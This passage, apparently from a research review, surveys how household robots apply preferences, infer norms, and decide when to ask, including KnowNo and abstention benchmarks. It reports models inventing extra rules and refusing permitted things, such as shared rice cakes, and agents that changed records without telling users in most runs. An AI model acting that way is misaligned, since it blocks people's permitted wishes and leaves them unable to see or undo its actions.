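#### Using what the robot remembers

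The models were fairly good at applying remembered preferences. In the three household weeks, the best model from each of six providers passed an average of 87.4% of the episodes on memory and personalisation. They averaged only 66.1% on episodes where they had to work out what a resident knew or believed.

A preference is harder to apply when nobody asks about it. In one episode, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue towel that Margaret keeps for guests, and his own is grey. GPT-5.6 Sol replied, "All right, Arthur," whereas GPT-6 Astra pointed out the mistake.

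Storing preferences in a searchable memory seems to help. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.0% of the household episodes when it read the full text of every earlier scene, and 77.4% when it used a memory that returned ten relevant facts per search. However, its score for the two roommates fell slightly.

The test was easier than real life in one respect. Before every episode, the model received a history in which the robot had always behaved correctly, even if the model itself had made mistakes. A real robot that misunderstood Margaret on Tuesday might store the misunderstanding and repeat it all week.

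#### When residents want different things

All seven models had their lowest pass rate in the week that focused on several people's wishes. The robot has to remember each person's wishes and also handle conflicts between them. In another episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is because she is still checking their plans. Arthur then asks the robot to bring it to him so he can look up the departure time. The robot should leave the notebook in place, explain why, and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur reading it there.

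The posterior formula doesn't resolve such conflicts, because each resident has their own θ. With enough feedback, the robot could be certain what Margaret and Arthur each want, and their wishes would still be incompatible. To settle the conflict, it may have to fall back on a commonsense prior about fairness, which might favor Margaret because she asked first and is still using the notebook.

#### Following a reversed rule

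In the Seollal week, the robot has house rules that a general default might not include, such as the rule that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam. Emma, who has an exam that afternoon, asks for something filling. Kim and colleagues describe eight attempts at this episode, four of which passed. The robot avoided the soup in all eight. But Kimi K3 and a model that Kim and colleagues had trained also refused to let Emma have the rice cakes from the ceremony table, because they missed Grandma's more recent decision that everyone could share them.

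A model could also pass such episodes by defaulting to Korean customs instead of following the stated rules. To check this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that, for example, the robot had to serve children before elders. Of the 57 model-episode pairs that passed under the original rule, 56 also passed under the reversed one. GPT-5.6 Sol handed an object to an elder with both hands when the rule required it and with one hand when the rule was reversed. In the only failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of model calls by repeatedly searching its memory, which doesn't suggest that it was following the original custom.

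This result seems to contradict RobotValues, where models told to prioritise a different value chose the right action no more often than chance. One difference is that "Serve children before elders" states what to do, while "Prioritise privacy" requires the model to work out which action best protects privacy, then choose it over an action it would otherwise prefer. This can explain only part of the gap, because naming a more specific value in RobotValues raised accuracy only slightly.

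The choice of models probably matters more. Most of the models in RobotValues were small, while the reversed-rule test used seven frontier models. GPT-4o, the weakest of the seven, contributed only one of the 57 pairs.

Kim and colleagues also counted only pairs that had passed under the original rule, which excluded models that couldn't manage the episode at all. Of the 77 possible pairs, 56 (73%) are known to have passed both versions. The 19.3% average for conflicting requests in RobotValues had no such filter. Still, the reversed-rule test would have detected a model that ignored the rules and served elders first out of habit, because that model would have passed the original version and failed the reversed one.

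Running both tests on the same models would show how much each difference matters. For now, an owner is probably better off telling a robot to knock before entering the study than telling it to value privacy.

### What can a robot learn if nobody corrects it?

A household can only state the rules it thinks of, and people don't always correct a robot when it breaks one. NormGym, the simulated cafés and shops with hidden rules, shows how much current models depend on correction. Li and colleagues tracked what each model believed the rule was over 200 steps of practice. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the rule and getting red crosses.

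The models applied what they did learn, mostly from their own violations, fairly well in new places. Claude Opus 5's success rate was only four points lower in new places than in the familiar café.

The models also invented rules. Li and colleagues split each model's final belief into separate statements and compared them with the true rule. They found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's statements were extra rules with no basis in the true one, such as claims that everyone had to avoid certain areas. A home robot with beliefs like these might break few real rules but needlessly refuse to enter the pantry.

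#### Silence as evidence

In NormGym, every violation gets an immediate red cross. In a home, the owner may be out, may not notice a violation or may be too polite to mention it, so the robot has to work out whether silence means approval.

With the same illustrative numbers as before, suppose the family sees the robot put the Lego car away and nobody objects. The probability of silence is 0.8 if they want the car put away and 0.1 if they want it left out. Silence multiplies the odds in favour of the default by eight, which more than cancels out one correction. If the family notices what the robot did only one time in ten, the two probabilities become 0.98 and 0.91, and silence is almost no evidence. A robot that ignored this difference would become more and more confident in its default even if its owners never noticed what it was doing.

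#### Learning by watching

The robot could also learn from what the family does with the car. Suppose the family leaves it on the desk on 95% of evenings if they want it out, and on 70% of evenings if they want it put away but don't always bother. Each evening on the desk multiplies the odds of "leave it out" by 0.95 / 0.7, or about 1.36. If the robot starts with a default probability of 0.8 that the car should be put away, five such evenings in a row should overturn it without anyone telling the robot. A default of 0.99 would take 16 evenings. The evenings aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher, but a robot that lives with a family has plenty of evenings to observe.

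The models in NormGym hardly used this kind of evidence. If the same is true in homes, a robot that nobody corrects will mostly keep its default, right or wrong, however long it works there. That would be worst for people who find it hard to object, such as a guest, or a resident who has trouble speaking.

Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other people's actions broke the rule. On rules it hadn't seen in training, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but they didn't test this.

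Existing language models may be enough if, as in APRICOT, the model proposes several possible house rules and an ordinary program keeps track of how well each one fits what the family does. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated agents use this Bayesian approach to infer rules from others' behaviour. The program would count every evening the car stayed on the desk, including those the language model would have ignored. But the language model would still have to propose the right rule, and the robot would have to recognise when the family was following it.

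Telling the robot the rule is more reliable for now. In NormGym, this roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate.

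## When should a robot ask, and when should it leave things alone?

A robot can learn a household's rules by asking, but every question interrupts somebody, and often the robot could leave the object alone instead. One way to choose is to compare expected losses. For each option, the robot multiplies the severity of each possible mistake by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the lowest total.

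### Two worked examples

Suppose the robot isn't sure whether the Lego car is a display model or a toy that belongs in its box. These illustrative costs are in arbitrary units of annoyance:

| Action | If it is a display model | If it is a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle it | 100 | 0 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 1 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the car is a display model, dismantling it has an expected loss of 100p and leaving it out has an expected loss of 1 − p. Dismantling is better than leaving it out only if p is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Asking is always worse than leaving the car out, because asking has a loss of 2 and leaving it out has an expected loss of at most 1.

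Next to the car is a handwritten note, and there is a 20% chance that somebody still needs it. Discarding a needed note costs 50. Keeping rubbish costs 10, perhaps because the family wants the desk completely clear for a visitor. The expected losses are:

- Discard: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- Keep: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Ask: 2

Here the robot should ask. More generally, let a be the cost of wrongly acting, b the cost of wrongly leaving something alone, c the cost of a question and p the probability that acting would be wrong. Asking is the best option when

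c/a < p < 1 − c/b

For the note, this range runs from 4% to 80%. For the car, the upper limit is 1 − 2/1 = −1, so no probability would justify a question. Asking is worthwhile only if both possible mistakes would be serious, and leaving the car out would be a minor one.

This result for the car covers only one evening. If there is a 30% chance that the car is a toy, leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.3 every evening. Over seven evenings that adds up to 2.1, so asking once would lead to a smaller loss, provided the robot remembers the answer.

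### Reversible actions and harmful inaction

Dismantling the car costs 100 because nobody can easily undo it. *Designing for Doubt*, a 2026 paper on autonomous agents, adds that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections, so the paper counts everything that follows as part of the cost. For example, once the robot has mixed the car's bricks with those from three other sets, the family can't rebuild the car even with the instructions.

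A robot needs less certainty to take an action that is easy to undo. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, points out that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it is reversible, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it is not. The robot can also take a reversible action instead of asking. Suppose it can put the note in a tray for doubtful papers. If somebody needs the note, having to find it there is a loss of 3, and if it is rubbish, having to throw it away later is a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than the loss from asking.

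However, people can undo an action only if they know about it. If a robot moves a note to a tray without telling anyone, the owner may not find it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested software agents on requests to change a record when the agent might have the wrong one. When the action was reversible, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one test condition. In another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

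Leaving things alone can also be the dangerous option. Suppose the robot finds a pan on a lit burner and nobody in the kitchen. Leaving a forgotten pan has a loss of 1,000, while turning off the heat under somebody's dinner has a loss of 3. Even if the chance that the cook has forgotten the pan is only 1%, the expected loss is 10 for leaving it and about 3 for turning off the burner. Asking would have a loss of 2 if the cook were in the next room. If the cook has gone out, waiting for a reply carries the same risk as leaving the pan, so the robot should turn off the burner and then tell somebody. Impact penalties that compare every action with doing nothing have trouble with such cases too.

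### Why the probabilities need calibration

These calculations are reliable only if the probabilities in them are accurate. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance that somebody needs the note, when the true figure for such notes is 20%. The robot calculates an expected loss of 1 for discarding the note, 9.8 for keeping it and 2 for asking, so it discards the note. The true expected loss of doing so is 10.

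A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. If it rates 100 notes as 20% likely to be needed, people should still need about 20 of them. Language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, and the Lego example requires a model to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance.

#### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate, without correcting the individual probabilities.

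The language model first proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The system then uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as scores. Scoring letters avoids a bias against steps with long descriptions.

To set the threshold, a person labels the correct option yᵢ in each of N example situations xᵢ. The system calculates how far the model's score f for that option fell short of 1:

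κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

It sorts these shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the user will accept. Call this value q. In a new situation x, the set of plausible options is

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks a person to choose.

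With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15%, q is the 341st smallest shortfall. If q is 0.9, the set includes every option with a score of at least 0.1. If the model then gives 0.6 to keeping the note, 0.3 to discarding it and very little to anything else, the robot asks because both options are in the set.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε. The new situation's shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or about 85%. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that this guarantee holds with 99% confidence for one fixed set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the model gave to a correct step.

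The guarantee holds even if the model is bad. A worse model just produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

#### What the robot achieved

These results come from two tests on real robots. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues chose the threshold so that both methods would be equally accurate.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | How often it asked |
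|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | No questions | 62% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks | Simple Set | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| Sorting toy food | No questions | 41% | Never |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps |

KnowNo met its success targets of 85% in the kitchen and 75% when sorting toy food. It asked fewer questions than Simple Set, but still asked many. In the food-sorting trials, which involved only three items each, it asked at least one question 92% of the time.

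#### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A threshold set in an office kitchen may not hold in a family home, and one set in that home may fail after a baby arrives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible when a system makes a sequence of decisions. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration examples from the person the robot will serve. Labelling 400 examples took between one and a half and four hours, so this approach needs a lot of the personal feedback that the default is meant to work without.

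The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If handwritten notes made up 10% of them, the robot could be wrong about every note and still be right 85% of the time overall.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how much is lost when the robot makes a mistake. If the set for the Lego car contains both "leave" and "dismantle", the robot asks, although leaving the car out would be a smaller loss than asking. If discarding the note scores 0.92 and keeping it scores 0.08, only discarding passes the threshold of 0.1, so the robot throws the note away. Even if those scores are true probabilities, discarding has an expected loss of 0.08 × 50 = 4, twice the loss from asking.

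### Reducing the number of questions

Later systems try to make the sets smaller. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) train the language model with a penalty for each set that contains both the right action and another high-scoring one. They tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, in a grid world with actions such as "turn left" and "pick up". With a target of 95%, the robot asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed about half of its missions without asking questions.

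The robot still met its target on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants. The types of task stayed the same, so the test shows that the threshold can work with new objects. It does not show whether the threshold would still work if what people consider appropriate were different.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, deal with overconfident scores by first having a VLM list what the user might mean. Told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", for instance, the model considers both left-handed and right-handed users. The score for option y is then

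P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) · P(θ | instruction), summed over the possible intentions θ

The last factor is a small commonsense prior over what the user wants. Plain step-by-step reasoning worked much worse and sometimes led the robot to ask almost every time. Yuan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of help. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm, since it can't do the task by itself.

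In a real test with a cup and two bins, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version with no calibration, a difference of only three trials in 20. *CovNav* (2026), a navigation system, uses conformal prediction and switches to slower reasoning when its model is uncertain, instead of asking a person.

#### Weighing the value of an answer

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, return to expected loss. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several accounts of what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if

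expected result after the answer − cost of asking > expected result of acting now

Like APRICOT, it therefore asks nothing if every plausible answer would lead to the same action.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. That was about six points more than a robot that always asked, and at least 13 points more than a model trained for these tasks, which asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR's score fell to 49.5%. This is some evidence that a good prior, in this case information about other users, reduces how much people have to specify.

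The comparison is imperfect because REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other systems could ask along the way. The users were also simulated, and real people may answer less helpfully.

In a separate test on answering ambiguous questions, where the user could correct the system afterwards, REVOIR asked the user fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections was also lower. A household robot that worked this way would move the keyboard to a sensible place and let the owner move it back, but would ask before throwing away the note.

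### Do models recognise when they lack an answer?

A robot can't ask a useful question unless it detects that something is missing. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested this with AbstainEQA, a benchmark released in December 2025. They showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions the viewers might ask a robot there. About a third (32.4%) lacked information the robot would need to answer them.

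For the benchmark, annotators wrote 1,636 questions that a robot shouldn't answer, and the researchers combined them with the same number of answerable ones. The table shows how often models and people correctly declined to answer:

| Why the robot should decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The images lack the information | The area of a bedroom | 86.3% | 51.9% | 99.1% |
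| It would have to touch something | The contents of a closed box | 60.9% | 25.1% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | The material of a teddy bear that isn't there | 39.7% | 13.2% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Whether a painting is beautiful | 15.1% | 13.4% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit the description | What is on "the white cabinet" when there are several | 4.4% | 3.7% | 88.6% |
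| **All questions** | | **42.8%** | **22.2%** | **91.2%** |

The models did worst on the last two types, where a household robot would most need to ask its owner. A robot that picks one of several white cabinets without asking could empty the wrong one. The questions about touching are less relevant, since a robot with an arm could just open the box.

Prompting the models to be careful didn't solve the problem. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, declined 28.6% of the unanswerable questions by default and 75.9% when reminded that it could decline. But the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Half the questions were unanswerable, so refusing at random would have given 50%. Training the model raised its score to 83.3%, but it did equally well when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. It had apparently learned to recognize unanswerable questions by their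 wording, such as starting with "who", without using the scene.

Newer models have replaced those in the table, but similar problems remain in software agents. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated users, who often left out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Together, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% of these concerned something the user had left out, and more than half were about a requirement the user had already stated.

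### How many questions will people tolerate?

An obvious objection is that a robot with a good default shouldn't need to ask much. Asking about only 1% of the 2,260 visible possessions in the Californian home would take about 23 questions. If the robot asked at KnowNo's rate in the kitchen, it would ask about 1,500, but Ren and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so a normal home should need far fewer.

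Studies of online shopping offer some evidence of how many questions people will answer. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 people answered a system's questions about products it was trying to find, and afterwards said they would be willing to answer six on average. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that people would answer a certain number of questions, but only if these were relevant and well chosen. The right number for a robot may be lower than six, because shoppers want the product and have set aside time to look for it, or higher, because a family can spread its answers over months.

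The burden of a question also depends on when the robot asks it. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, who studied robots that need help from people in offices, warn that asking too often or at the wrong time can annoy people, while asking too rarely can leave the task unfinished. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) uses a study of people answering queries during another task to help a feeding robot estimate how much its questions add to a person's workload. *PACT* (2026) limits how many questions a household robot can ask and stores the answers for later days.

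People also make mistakes, and the 2020 shopping study found that about 17% of their answers were wrong. For the handwritten note, that error rate would add 0.2 × 0.17 × 50 + 0.8 × 0.17 × 10, or about 3.1, to the expected loss from asking. The total would be 5.1, still less than the 8 for keeping the note. Wrong answers hurt KnowNo's performance more, because its guarantee assumes correct answers. If the robot asked every time and 17% of the answers were wrong, its success rate could fall from 85% to about 71%.

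But a robot that stays silent also makes more work for owners, because they have to figure out what it doesn't know. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people chose what to teach a household robot about their belongings, with or without questions from the robot. The questions did not significantly change their overall workload, and people felt less need to keep checking whether they had forgotten something. These people had come to teach the robot, so the result doesn't show that they would welcome the same questions during dinner. It suggests that a robot could save many of its questions for a short session when it first arrives, and rely on its default or a reversible action the rest of the time.
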